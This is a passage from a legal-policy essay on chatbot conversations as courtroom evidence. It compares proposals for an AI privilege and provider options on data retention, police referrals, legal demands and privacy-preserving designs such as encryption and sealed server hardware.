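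A separate amendment to Rule 609, which governs the use of past convictions to attack a witness's credibility, would help defendants who want to testify. Prosecutors would have to show that the probative value of certain convictions substantially outweighs the prejudice to the defendant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended final approval of the change in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Chat logs would still fall under Rule 403, which requires the party opposing the evidence to show that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value.

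### England's more open approach

In English law, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets prosecutors introduce evidence of a defendant's bad character if it is relevant to an important disputed issue, including whether he has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. The judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal warned that a single previous conviction will often not be enough to show a propensity.

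The Act defines bad character as misconduct or a disposition towards it, and misconduct means an offence or "other reprehensible behaviour". A threat to burn down a relative's house would probably qualify, but a private request for a violent picture is much less certain to. If it doesn't, the bad character rules would not apply, and the request would only have to be relevant and fair to admit.

The English approach is honest in that a judge can ask directly whether a defendant's past makes him more likely to have committed the crime. But it also admits much of the evidence that the American rule is meant to exclude.

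### Character in civil cases

The ban on propensity evidence also applies in US civil cases, but the notice requirement in Rule 404(b) does not. Civil parties usually learn through discovery which messages the other side has. Civil defendants also lack a criminal defendant's right to introduce evidence of their own good character.

Suppose a 58-year-old saleswoman sues for age discrimination, and discovery shows that her manager once asked ChatGPT for jokes about old people who can't use computers. She could call the jokes evidence of motive. Sonenshein quotes an objection to such arguments from Lisa Marshall, who wrote that plaintiffs usually use an employer's past acts to show a discriminatory mindset, and then infer that the employer acted on it. That reasoning is close to a character argument. If the manager had asked ChatGPT how to get rid of the saleswoman before she reached retirement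 age, the prompt would be direct evidence about the decision in dispute.

Civil courts sometimes have to decide what a person's character is. In a custody dispute, a judge may need to know whether a parent is violent, and a defamation claim may depend on whether the plaintiff is dishonest. The ban on character evidence does not apply in such cases, because nobody is using character to prove what the person did on a particular occasion. A parent's messages to a chatbot could therefore matter more in a custody hearing than in a criminal trial.

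The danger of unfair prejudice is also smaller when a judge decides alone, without a jury, as in the Krafton case and most custody disputes. A judge who has to rule on whether to exclude a message has usually read it already.

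## Proposals for a new AI privilege

A judge can keep an unfairly prejudicial chat log from the jury, but by then the other side has usually read it. A privilege would let the user withhold the conversation from the other side too. Since 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, a New York Times opinion writer and Arizona legislators have proposed versions of an *AI privilege*. Several law professors instead favor adapting existing protections or regulating what companies do with the data.

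### How new privileges arise

Legislatures can create privileges by statute. In 1998, Congress gave taxpayers a privilege for tax advice from accountants and some other non-lawyers, but excluded criminal cases. A new privilege in the federal evidence rules would also need Congress's approval to take effect.

Federal judges can create privileges too. In 1975 Congress rejected a draft list of specific privileges and adopted Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which judges develop privilege law in the light of "reason and experience". The Supreme Court used that power in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had shot a man dead and then attended about 50 counselling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the session notes, but Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over. The trial judge told jurors they could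 presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged. It thought patients would not speak openly to a therapist who might have to reveal what they said, so without a privilege much of the evidence litigants wanted was "unlikely to come into being". Another reason was that all 50 states already had some form of the privilege. The law professors Roth and Wexler point out in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026) that any federal trial judge could create an AI privilege after finding that it served interests important enough to outweigh the need for the evidence.

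A judge asked to recognize an AI privilege would have no consensus among the states to cite. The usefulness and intimacy of AI conversations would not be enough to justify one either. In his dissent in *Jaffee*, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that most people would suffer more from losing their mother's advice than a therapist's, yet no privilege protects what they tell their mothers.

A state's privilege applies in its own courts. Under Rule 501, federal courts also apply it in civil cases where state law decides the claim, such as a contract dispute between people from different states. In federal criminal cases, however, federal law determines what is privileged. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use evidence of a Tennessee senator's work in the legislature, even though he might have kept it out of a state prosecution. A California AI privilege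 would not have protected Jonathan Rinderknecht's prompts at his federal trial in Los Angeles. But if many states passed such laws, federal judges might follow their example, as the Court did in *Jaffee*.

### Proposals for a broad privilege

On 5 June 2025, two days after OpenAI objected to the order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations, Sam Altman wrote on X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". That September, Altman (2025) repeated the idea in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wanted the "same level of protection" for the sensitive questions and private concerns that people bring to AI, and wrote that OpenAI was urging policymakers to adopt it.

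Altman did not specify who would hold the privilege or when a court could override it. He listed exceptions, including threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and massive cyberattacks, but these describe when OpenAI's automated monitoring might pass a conversation to human reviewers. If a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. He proposed no legal duties for providers, although he wrote that OpenAI was developing security features to keep conversations private even from its own employees.

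Federal courts protect conversations with psychotherapists but have generally refused to recognise a privilege for other doctors. An AI privilege modelled on the protection for conversations with a surgeon, for example, would therefore do little for a user facing federal charges.

DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, a reprint of a New York Times opinion essay from late 2025, proposes a more detailed "AI interaction privilege" that would cover conversations in which a user seeks advice or works through emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app, or claim the privilege later if the context supported it. Courts could still obtain conversations that someone used to plan or carry out a crime. A provider would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believed that the user was an immediate danger to anyone or "has already caused harm".

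The last condition goes well beyond a therapist's duty to warn, which concerns future violence. A user's confession to an old assault could trigger mandatory disclosure, although such secrets are among the main reasons to want a privilege. In the essay's own, milder example, the privilege would protect what Rinderknecht told ChatGPT about burning a Bible, but not his question about cigarettes, which the essay equates with an internet search. Judge Hwang kept the Bible evidence from the first jury, so the privilege would have changed little at that trial, but it might have kept the statement out of the public criminal complaint.

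Arizona legislators came closest to enacting a privilege. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) has a single operative sentence, which would make a person's communication with an AI privileged if that person "would have been entitled to privileged communication" when seeking the advice from a human professional. The main sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a lawyer, argued that people can get good legal or medical advice only if they describe all the facts, including their own wrongdoing. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that Kolodin wanted the courts to work out the details because AI changes too quickly for a part-time legislature.

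A House committee approved the bill 6–0, and the full House passed it in February. A Senate committee held it on 11 March, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead since 14 June.

The bill would have left much for the courts to decide, since it contained no definition of artificial intelligence, no duties for providers and no provision on who held the privilege, though the user is the obvious candidate. Judges would also have had the harder task of deciding whether a chatbot had taken the place of a professional. A man who tells a companion chatbot about his guilt might otherwise have told a therapist, whose notes would be privileged, or a friend, who might have to testify. The existing exceptions would probably have carried over, because a client who seeks a lawyer's help with a fraud is not entitled to privilege.

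New York legislators have considered nearly the opposite approach. StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical advice* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit chatbots from giving such advice and let users sue chatbot owners who broke the ban.

### Proposals based on existing rules

Roth and Wexler think attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with chatbots. In *Kovel*, the 1961 case about an accountant, the court asked whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client's consultation with the lawyer. They argue that this test has never depended on who chose the helper, so it should not matter that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer provides and one the client brings.

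On this view, a client could protect a conversation by showing that he needed the chatbot to organise his information or to explain his problem in words his lawyer would understand. His lawyer could support this claim with a sworn statement. Requests for a second opinion would not always be protected. Some courts would require the chatbot to be more than useful. One federal appeals court requires the helper to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve a specialised purpose.

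Roth and Wexler would also let clients argue that their lawyers were too busy to do enough research. They describe public defenders in San Francisco who risked jail for contempt rather than take on more cases. The established decisions mostly concern a skill the lawyer lacked, such as a foreign language, but Roth and Wexler reply that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the language. That argument is too broad, since a lawyer with unlimited time would hardly need any help. A court could accept it for a client whose public defender had no time to meet with him, without extending it to everyone with a busy lawyer.

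Their approach requires no new statute or new action by providers. The client would hold the privilege and would have to prove that it applied, and the usual crime-fraud exception would remain. Prosecutors could still seize the conversations with a warrant, but a separate team might have to remove the privileged ones before the prosecutors read the rest. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost even under the test they consider correct.

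Their approach does less for people who never get a lawyer. Vyas's *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (2026) focuses on people who represent themselves in civil cases. The federal rules give nearly absolute protection to a lawyer's *opinion work product*, meaning mental impressions, conclusions and legal theories about the case. An opponent with a substantial need can obtain other work product. Courts disagree about whether a self-represented litigant's opinions get the stronger protection.

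Vyas would add "a party" to the people whose opinions Rule 26(b)(3)(B) protects, as Jennifer Gundlach and Zeus Smith had already proposed. The change would cover the litigant's prompts but perhaps not the chatbot's replies, so Vyas suggests also adding the sentence "A generative artificial intelligence system is considered such 'other representative.'" A broader version would protect any document an AI system produced for the lawsuit, but Vyas thinks it might go too far.

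Judges could meanwhile ask both sides to label their AI conversations red, yellow or green. Red would mark legal opinions and strategy, which are probably protected, and green would mark plain facts, which are ordinarily open to discovery. Yellow would mark conversations that mix the two, which a judge would read privately. If a tenant uploaded her lease and asked whether she could break it, the conversation would be yellow, because her question and the answer would be red and the lease green.

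Work product protection covers only preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not protect a user who had asked ChatGPT to draft a contract. Many self-represented litigants don't know they have to claim it, and Vyas suggests presuming that it applies. As a last resort, a judge could exclude a conversation as unfairly prejudicial. In *United States v. Segui* (2019), a judge excluded a defendant's search about when it is legal to kill someone, but not his searches about ways to kill. In a civil case, exclusion at trial may come too late, because an opponent who has read the litigant's strategy can already use it to negotiate a better settlement.

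### Is the case for a privilege strong enough?

Ira Robbins, the law professor whom Judge Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*, opposes a privilege for AI conversations. *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) argues that privileges protect relationships with people who have a duty to keep secrets. A chatbot has no licence to lose and cannot owe anyone loyalty. Its ability to do some of a therapist's work does not justify a privilege, any more than a calculator's ability to do an accountant's sums would.

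A legislature could partly fill this gap by requiring providers to keep conversations secret and punishing those that don't. Some existing privileges, such as the spousal privilege, also don't depend on professional discipline. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* (2026) adds that a company's standard warning about legal demands should not by itself defeat confidentiality, because no company can exempt itself from a court order. These replies weaken the argument about duties, but they do not establish that confiding in a chatbot does enough good to justify losing evidence. When the Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee*, it had decades of clinical and state experience to draw on for that question.

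Robbins also doubts that a privilege would make people much more candid, since they already tell unprivileged services sensitive things. The survey by Tran and colleagues supports him, since many ChatGPT users confided in it despite their doubts about privacy. Under the reasoning in *Jaffee*, the psychotherapist privilege deprives courts of little evidence because patients would not have confided in a therapist without it. That reasoning works against an AI privilege, because people already confess to chatbots without one and courts would lose evidence that now exists.

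That could change as more users see chat logs in the news. The New York Times essay predicts a "massive chilling effect". If people did stop confiding in chatbots, a privilege would keep less evidence out of court and do more good.

Fairness is an argument for a privilege even if people would confide in AI without one. Vyas cites an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and asks what rule people would choose if they did not know whether they could afford a lawyer. A rich litigant can discuss the weaknesses of her case with a lawyer in private, while a poor one who discusses them with ChatGPT may have to show the conversation to her opponent. Robbins makes a similar point about therapy but concludes that the remedy for gaps in care is more services rather than a privilege. More services are a reasonable long-term answer,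 but they do not help someone with a court date next month. The fairness argument is strong for legal preparation and much weaker for companion chatbots, because nobody, rich or poor, has a privilege for conversations with friends.

Robbins also objects that courts could not sort billions of conversations by purpose, but a judge would need to examine only those that someone demands and the user withholds. In the *Tate* case in Texas, the judge did this by reading the ChatGPT conversations privately. A single conversation can still be hard to divide into privileged and unprivileged parts. Vyas gives the example of a user who confesses to a murder and then asks about the legal consequences. Both would be privileged if he had said them to his lawyer. Roth and Wexler would protect the confession only if he needed to tell the chatbot about the murder to get a lawyer's help. Vyas leaves the question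 open.

Another concern is that people would share damaging material with a chatbot to make it privileged. Courts already stop clients from doing this with lawyers and could apply the same rule to chatbots.

### Would a privilege protect AI companies?

Robbins warns that an AI privilege would mainly shield providers, because courts and regulators need conversations to find out how chatbots behave. Altman suggested the idea while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, which gives the warning some force.

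Proposals usually give the privilege to the user. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* assumes this, by analogy with attorney-client privilege, which belongs to the client. A company could not then invoke the privilege against a user who wanted to rely on the conversation. The same should be true after a user dies, because the people who administer an estate can normally waive the dead person's privilege. Under such a privilege, Adam Raine's family could still have used his ChatGPT conversations against OpenAI.

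A privilege that belongs to the user works poorly when somebody else sues the AI company. The estate of Suzanne Adams wants the ChatGPT history of her son, who killed her and then himself. The privilege would belong to his estate, which might refuse to waive it. In the copyright case, The New York Times could not have asked the users behind 20 million conversations for waivers. If users had sought legal, medical or emotional advice in only 1% of those conversations, somebody would have had to find and remove 200,000 of them. OpenAI would have been the obvious choice to do this, but it had its own reasons to remove more than the privilege covered.

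A legislature could reduce this problem by having a neutral expert sort the conversations, or by letting courts use de-identified conversations to test how a product behaves. Either exception would weaken the promise of confidentiality to users, since removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation.

In return for a privilege, companies would probably have to give up some of their own access to users' conversations. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify hiding conversations from courts while the provider examines them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require a legal ban on such access, or a system in which the provider cannot read the conversations. Altman's promise about OpenAI's employees is a step in that direction, but he did not offer to stop training on users' conversations.

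### Confidentiality without a privilege

Robbins would rather have legislatures regulate companies that handle especially sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health or sexual assault. The statutes he proposes would limit what providers collect, how long they keep it and how they use it, with independent audits and penalties. Courts could authorise disclosure in emergencies and serious cases. He also wants regulators to punish companies that misleadingly describe their chatbots as "privileged" or "confidential". He notes that European data protection law gives people strong rights over their data without any privilege for AI conversations.

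A confidentiality statute can bar a chatbot company from selling or misusing a user's confession and still let a judge order the company to produce it. US health law has the same limit. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with medical records but lets them comply with court orders and some subpoenas. A patient who wants to keep a therapist's notes out of court has to rely on privilege instead.

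Legislators appear more interested in regulation than in privilege. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a ban on selling health data from AI chatbots, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) helped draft the People-First Chatbot Act, which would require disclosures and safeguards from chatbot operators.

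### Three conversations under each proposal

Suppose a shop owner's former business partner threatens to sue her. Before hiring a lawyer, she asks a chatbot whether she broke their contract by keeping a customer list. In a second conversation, a man tells a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend, that he injured a cyclist last year and drove away. He says he feels guilty but doesn't ask for legal advice. In a third, another man asks a chatbot how to get into his former girlfriend's building on Friday so he can attack her.

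Some entries in the table are inferences, because the proposals do not deal with every situation.

| Proposal | Legal question before hiring a lawyer | Confession to a companion chatbot | Plan to hurt someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Privileged | Probably privileged, as a private concern | OpenAI's staff may review it; no rule on whether a court may see it |
| New York Times essay | Privileged | Covered as emotional processing, but the provider may have to disclose it because he has already caused harm | Not privileged; the provider must report an immediate danger |
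| Arizona bill | Privileged in state courts | Privileged only if the court compares the chatbot to a therapist or another professional | Probably not privileged; no duty to report |
| Roth and Wexler | Privileged if she needed the chat to get help from a lawyer; otherwise perhaps work product | Not protected | Not protected |
| Vyas | Her legal reasoning and the replies are protected in a civil case; the facts have weaker protection or none | Not protected | Not protected |
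| Robbins | No privilege; a judge can restrict who reads it | No privilege; a statute could limit its use and require a judge's approval for access | No privilege; a statute could allow emergency disclosure |

The shop owner has the best claim. She would have had a privilege if she had asked a lawyer the same question. Vyas's proposed rule would protect her thinking while leaving the customer list open to discovery, and it would not depend on whether a chatbot resembles a lawyer.

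The proposals differ mainly on who must act on the planned attack. *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (Newman, 2026) reported that a Canadian school shooting and a French weapons raid had intensified debate over what companies should do when users reveal violent plans. Only the New York Times essay would require a provider to report the man. Allowing a court to read the conversation later would not protect his former girlfriend from an attack on Friday.

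The confession is the hardest of the three. It may be the only evidence of who hit the cyclist, and the driver might never have written it if he had expected the police to read it. If he had told a therapist, the therapist could normally have kept it confidential. A privilege for companion chatbots would give him the same protection, but without a therapist who might have persuaded him to turn himself in.

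## What providers could change

Confidentiality statutes like those Robbins wants may take years to pass, but AI companies already control most of what happens to a conversation. They choose how long to keep it, when to report it to the police, and whether their own staff can read it. Most choices that protect users from disclosure also remove evidence that someone else may need.

### Keeping less

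Pfefferkorn sums up the case for short retention as "if you keep it, they will come", meaning that investigators eventually ask for any readable data a company holds. Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that a single stored conversation can lead to a police referral, a government demand, disclosure in a lawsuit or exposure in a data breach. Deleting the conversation early reduces all four risks.

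If a user writes 20 messages a day, a provider that deletes messages after 30 days holds about 600 at any time, while one that keeps them for 18 months holds about 11,000. If one innocent message in 1,000 looks sinister out of context, the shorter history has a 45% chance of containing at least one such message, and the longer history almost certainly contains several.

Robbins recommends short default retention periods. Users of the main consumer services now mostly have to choose short retention themselves, for example by opening a temporary chat. A short default would inconvenience people who return to old conversations and hurt anyone who later needed one as evidence. Providers could solve the first problem by saving the history on the user's device, although police could still search the device.

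When a user deletes a conversation, providers could also tell the user what remains, such as uploaded files or safety scores, and when they will erase each item. To do that, they would have to track every copy.

OpenAI's locked chats, introduced in October 2026, hide conversations behind a four-digit PIN but do not change how long the company keeps them. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that locking does not override OpenAI's legal obligations either. Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the locked chats, so a user with a duty to preserve evidence could breach it by resetting the PIN.

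A provider that wants to delete ordinary chats quickly can still store flagged ones separately for longer, as Anthropic's retention rules allow. This keeps evidence of misuse, but people whom the software wrongly flags lose the benefit of early deletion. A provider could reduce that harm by having a person confirm each flag before the longer period applies. It would also need to restrict access, because a collection of the most alarming conversations would attract hackers as well as subpoenas. OpenAI let only a small, audited legal and security team access the data it preserved for the copyright case, according to its *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

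### Answering legal demands

Like Anthropic, OpenAI promises to notify users of government demands, but it sets no minimum number of days between the notice and the disclosure. A fixed period, such as two weeks, would give users time to find a lawyer. The provider can save its own copy of the logs before it sends the notice, so that a suspect cannot use the time to destroy them. A suspect could still destroy evidence elsewhere, such as on a phone, but a judge can forbid notice if that risk is serious.

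When a judge forbids the company from notifying the user, only the company can object. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would challenge such a demand on the user's behalf. Committing to challenge any demand that looked too broad would cost the company legal fees and slow some investigations.

The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, and thinks Anthropic could state its warrant requirement more precisely. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad or vague. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for content. Those totals do not show whether OpenAI contested the other 13 or had no matching data.

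In civil cases, OpenAI accepts demands only if they come from one of two California courts or go through a California court. It may also object if a litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the opponent. These requirements discourage speculative demands, but they add costs for a litigant with little money and a good reason to ask.

EFF also wants companies to publish the number of bulk demands they receive. OpenAI and Anthropic publish request totals without a separate category for reverse searches. If police asked who had entered a common prompt and the provider identified 5,000 accounts, the demand might appear as a single request. A useful report would state how many reverse searches the company received, how many accounts matched and how many of those it disclosed. Publishing these figures would cost little. If a small number might reveal a secret investigation, the company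 could publish a range, as it does for national security demands.

### When to report a user to the police

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments had made only 146 requests for content in the first six months of the year. OpenAI's own referrals may therefore bring more users to police attention than warrants do.

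Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its figure of more than 200 referrals. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The most useful addition would be the number of cases in which police found a real threat.

False alarms are hard to avoid because very few users are planning violence. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. If OpenAI's software and reviewers identified half of those people and wrongly reported one innocent user in a million, OpenAI would report 60 attackers and about 1,200 innocent people. If a stricter threshold cut the error rate to one in ten million but found only a quarter of the attackers, OpenAI would report 30 attackers and about 120 innocent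 people. The stricter threshold would spare about 1,080 innocent people a visit from the police but miss 30 more attackers. These rates are invented, but any provider that sets a threshold faces the same trade-off.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge killings could push companies towards a lower threshold for reporting users. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026 for not reporting the killer, whose account the company had suspended eight months before the attack. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

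OpenAI says the conversations justified suspending the account but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting police. Jung Ho-sun (2026), a South Korean lawyer, argues in a column on the case that a company may have had a legal duty even if the conversations did not meet its own standard. He adds that, paradoxically, a company that looks for dangerous conversations may face greater liability than one that never looks. Since he doesn't think companies can stop looking, he recommends that they decide in advance how to judge whether a threat is specific, has an identifiable target and is imminent, and that they keep a permanent record of who made each decision and why.

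Publishing the threshold for police referrals would let users and courts judge it, though it might help a few people word their threats to avoid detection. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without a published threshold for either. Self-harm needs a separate rule. According to Tech Issues Today, OpenAI at one stage said it was not referring self-harm cases to police because those conversations are private and police welfare checks can do harm.

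### Warning the user

A chatbot could warn users early in a conversation that what they type may become evidence. If someone typed "I hit a parked car and drove off, what should I do?", the service could show a short notice saying that it stores the conversation, that a court may order its disclosure, and that a talk with a lawyer would normally be privileged. After Ryan Schaefer damaged the cars in Missouri, ChatGPT gave him similar advice, but only once he had incriminated himself.

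The notice should not suggest deleting the chat, since the user may already have a duty to preserve it. An opponent could also argue that a user who kept typing after reading the notice had no expectation of confidentiality. A general explanation at sign-up would carry less of that risk, but users would be more likely to forget it. Either approach would discourage some confessions that would have helped police and victims.

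When someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about suicide, it should first direct them to immediate help. It could then explain in one sentence whether anyone at the company might read the chat or contact someone. Opening with a warning about courts would be a poor response because it might end the conversation. Crisis messages alone may not be enough, as the dispute over Adam Raine's chats illustrates.

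For violence, OpenAI is going further than warnings. It said in October that ChatGPT would share potentially dangerous information more cautiously if a user's recent chats showed warning signs, and that it planned to let ChatGPT end conversations in which the user fixated on violence. These measures may interrupt someone planning violence, but they could also cut off a crime novelist or someone trying to talk through an obsession.

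### Designs that leave little to hand over

A provider that can read a conversation can be ordered to produce it, so the strongest protections limit what the provider can read. The simplest is to run the model on the user's phone or computer. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider this less worrying than processing on a server, but note that some AI features need more computing power than a device has.

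Providers could also encrypt conversations with a key that only the user holds. This works well for stored history, because the provider keeps the encrypted text but can't read it. But a model on the provider's server still has to read each new prompt to answer it. *Fully homomorphic encryption* would let the server compute on the prompt without decrypting it, but *AI Assistants* describes such methods as far from practical for AI models.

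Sam Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI was seriously considering encryption, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, OpenAI included encryption on the user's device in its long-term plans. The locked chats it launched a year later do not include this encryption.

Meta's Incognito Chat uses a third design, in which the model runs inside sealed server hardware (a *trusted execution environment*). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes how it works. Before sending a prompt, the user's phone checks a cryptographic certificate showing that the server is running the software Meta has publicly logged. The phone then encrypts the prompt with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed hardware. An outside company, Fastly, relays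 the encrypted prompt so that Meta does not learn who sent it. The hardware decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the reply and then erases the conversation from its memory.

This protection depends on the hardware and software working as Meta describes. The security firm Trail of Bits found eight serious flaws in the system, which Meta fixed before launch. Barczentewicz (2026) notes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that the graphics chips' memory is still unencrypted, but considers the remaining attacks much harder than serving a subpoena. The ACLU of Oregon is more sceptical, arguing that users still have to trust a company that faces legal compulsion and could have a malicious insider.

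Apple announced a similar design in 2024. According to Fried's *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* (2026), Meta plans to offer one for its personal assistant, Muse, although the assistant's default setting allows training on users' interactions.

Business customers can also sign zero-retention contracts. *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs* reports that the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT conversations did not affect customers with these contracts. But the provider's systems still process every customer prompt, so another court might order the company to start saving those prompts.

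If police served Meta with a warrant for a suspect's Incognito Chats, Meta could produce his account details and any ordinary conversations he had with Meta AI. It would have no Incognito prompts or outputs to produce, except any he had reported to Meta. It should also be unable to match particular Incognito requests to his account, because a relay hides his IP address and the system uses anonymous credentials. The police would have to search his phone for screenshots or other copies, which TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) lists among the things the mode does not protect.

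| Design | What the provider could still produce | Where else a copy may be | Safety monitoring lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Account and download records; anything the user backs up to the provider | The device | All monitoring by the provider; the model can still refuse |
| Stored history encrypted with the user's key | Account data, message times and unreadable text; any flagged text kept separately | The user's devices | Review of past chats; checks on new prompts can continue |
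| Sealed server hardware | Account data; messages the user reported | The user's device | Human review and police referrals; automated refusals can continue |
| Zero-retention contract | Account and billing data; any safety records the contract allows | The customer's own systems | Later review; checks on new prompts can continue |

Sealed hardware still allows some safeguards. Christakis and Swire describe programs inside it that check prompts and replies, and the system can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around a refusal. But no employee sees the attempts, so nobody can call the police or notice that several accounts are working together.

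A provider could have the hardware send out conversations that its software flags as dangerous. Barczentewicz objects that the company would then hold readable copies, which courts could demand and hackers could steal. Users also could not know in advance which of their words the software would flag.

### Who needs the logs

Adam Raine's parents could quote his conversations because copies existed. If a teenager used a mode in which messages disappear, his family might never learn whether the chatbot had discouraged him from suicide or helped him plan it. MyJoyOnline raised this concern about Incognito Chat. The chatbot's provider would also lose evidence, including any that its chatbot had behaved well.

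Defendants may also need old chats. For example, prosecutors might accuse a woman of poisoning her husband in May with a drug she had asked a chatbot about. If she had first asked about it in January because her doctor had prescribed it, that conversation would help her. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days would have erased it before anyone suspected her.

A criminal defendant would have more trouble getting a helpful conversation if it belonged to someone else, such as a witness who had told a chatbot that he invented his story, than if it were her own. OpenAI's policy on government requests excludes criminal defendants, and the Stored Communications Act, if it applies, would probably prevent them from getting the text from the company with a subpoena. OpenAI could at least agree to preserve an account at a defence lawyer's request, as it does for the police, while a judge decided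 whether the witness had to hand over the chat. It would need safeguards against people who wanted to preserve a former partner's conversations out of spite.

Providers use logs to investigate organised misuse. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* describes how OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. A single request to write a polite email from a law firm looks harmless, so investigators may have to compare many requests made over weeks to recognise a scam.

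### Why a company in a lawsuit cannot simply delete sooner

A provider that wants to keep less data may already have a legal duty to preserve some of it. OpenAI is defending the copyright cases and dozens of lawsuits over violence and suicide, so it must preserve relevant conversations regardless of its ordinary retention policy. If it now introduced a 30-day limit for all users, its opponents could accuse it of destroying evidence, and a judge might treat the timing as a sign of intent.

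The company could first set aside the conversations that each case required, then apply the shorter limit to the rest. That is practical when a lawsuit concerns one user, but much harder when it concerns how ChatGPT behaves in general, because almost any conversation could then be relevant. The safest course would be to agree on a representative sample with the other side, or ask the judge to approve one, before deleting anything.

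It is less clear whether a company in that position could move its users to sealed hardware. The switch would not destroy existing evidence, but the company would stop recording evidence that it used to save routinely. An optional mode planned for privacy reasons would be easier to defend than a compulsory one introduced just after a demand for the company's logs.

Data preserved for one case can become available in another. OpenAI said it could use the conversations it preserved for the Times lawsuit only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant creates a legal obligation, so police could presumably obtain a conversation that a user had deleted and OpenAI had kept only because of the lawsuit.

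### Promises that hold up in court

Judge Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy in *Heppner* gives companies a reason to write such policies carefully. The version of OpenAI's policy that ConductAtlas quotes lets the company share personal data, including information about users' interactions, with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties in compliance with the law". An opponent could cite the words "industry peers" and "other third parties" to argue that a user had no reason to expect confidentiality.

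A company could instead promise to keep conversations confidential unless a warrant or court order required disclosure or someone's life was in danger. This would strengthen the comparison with email providers. It could also help a client who had pasted in a lawyer's advice argue that the advice was still privileged, although the chatbot itself would not count as a lawyer.

Robbins points out that companies can change their terms, which makes their promises weaker than a professional's duty of secrecy. A provider could partly address this by promising not to apply weaker terms to old conversations. It could also publish every past version of its policy, so users could prove what it had promised when they typed a message.

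A company must comply with a valid court order even if it has promised its users privacy. If it holds a readable copy of their chats and tells them that nobody else will ever see it, they may confide things that the company later has to disclose.

OpenAI's encryption plan has a similar problem. The company said in November 2025 that the planned features would keep conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI", but also that reviewers might see serious threats. The two statements cannot both be true of the same conversation. OpenAI could more accurately say that it would be able to read a chat only if its software flagged it, and that a court could then demand the flagged copy.

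Meta can make a stronger promise about Incognito Chat, but only while its design stays the same. Five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages, saying few people used it. A company that sells privacy by design should therefore commit to telling users before it changes the design.

### Three policies compared

A company could combine these choices in three coherent ways. Under the first policy, it deletes every conversation after 30 days and gives users two weeks' notice before disclosing anything, unless a judge forbids the notice or there is an emergency. Under the second, it keeps conversations for three years, but employees can open one only with recorded approval, and outsiders need a warrant or a judge's order. Under the third, every conversation takes place in sealed hardware and the company stores none of them.

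The table shows how these policies would apply to a warrant for something a fraud suspect typed 90 days ago, a lawsuit by parents who want the last six months of their dead son's chats, and a user who types tonight that he will shoot his former manager in the morning.

| Policy | Fraud warrant | Parents' lawsuit | Threat tonight | Value it puts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
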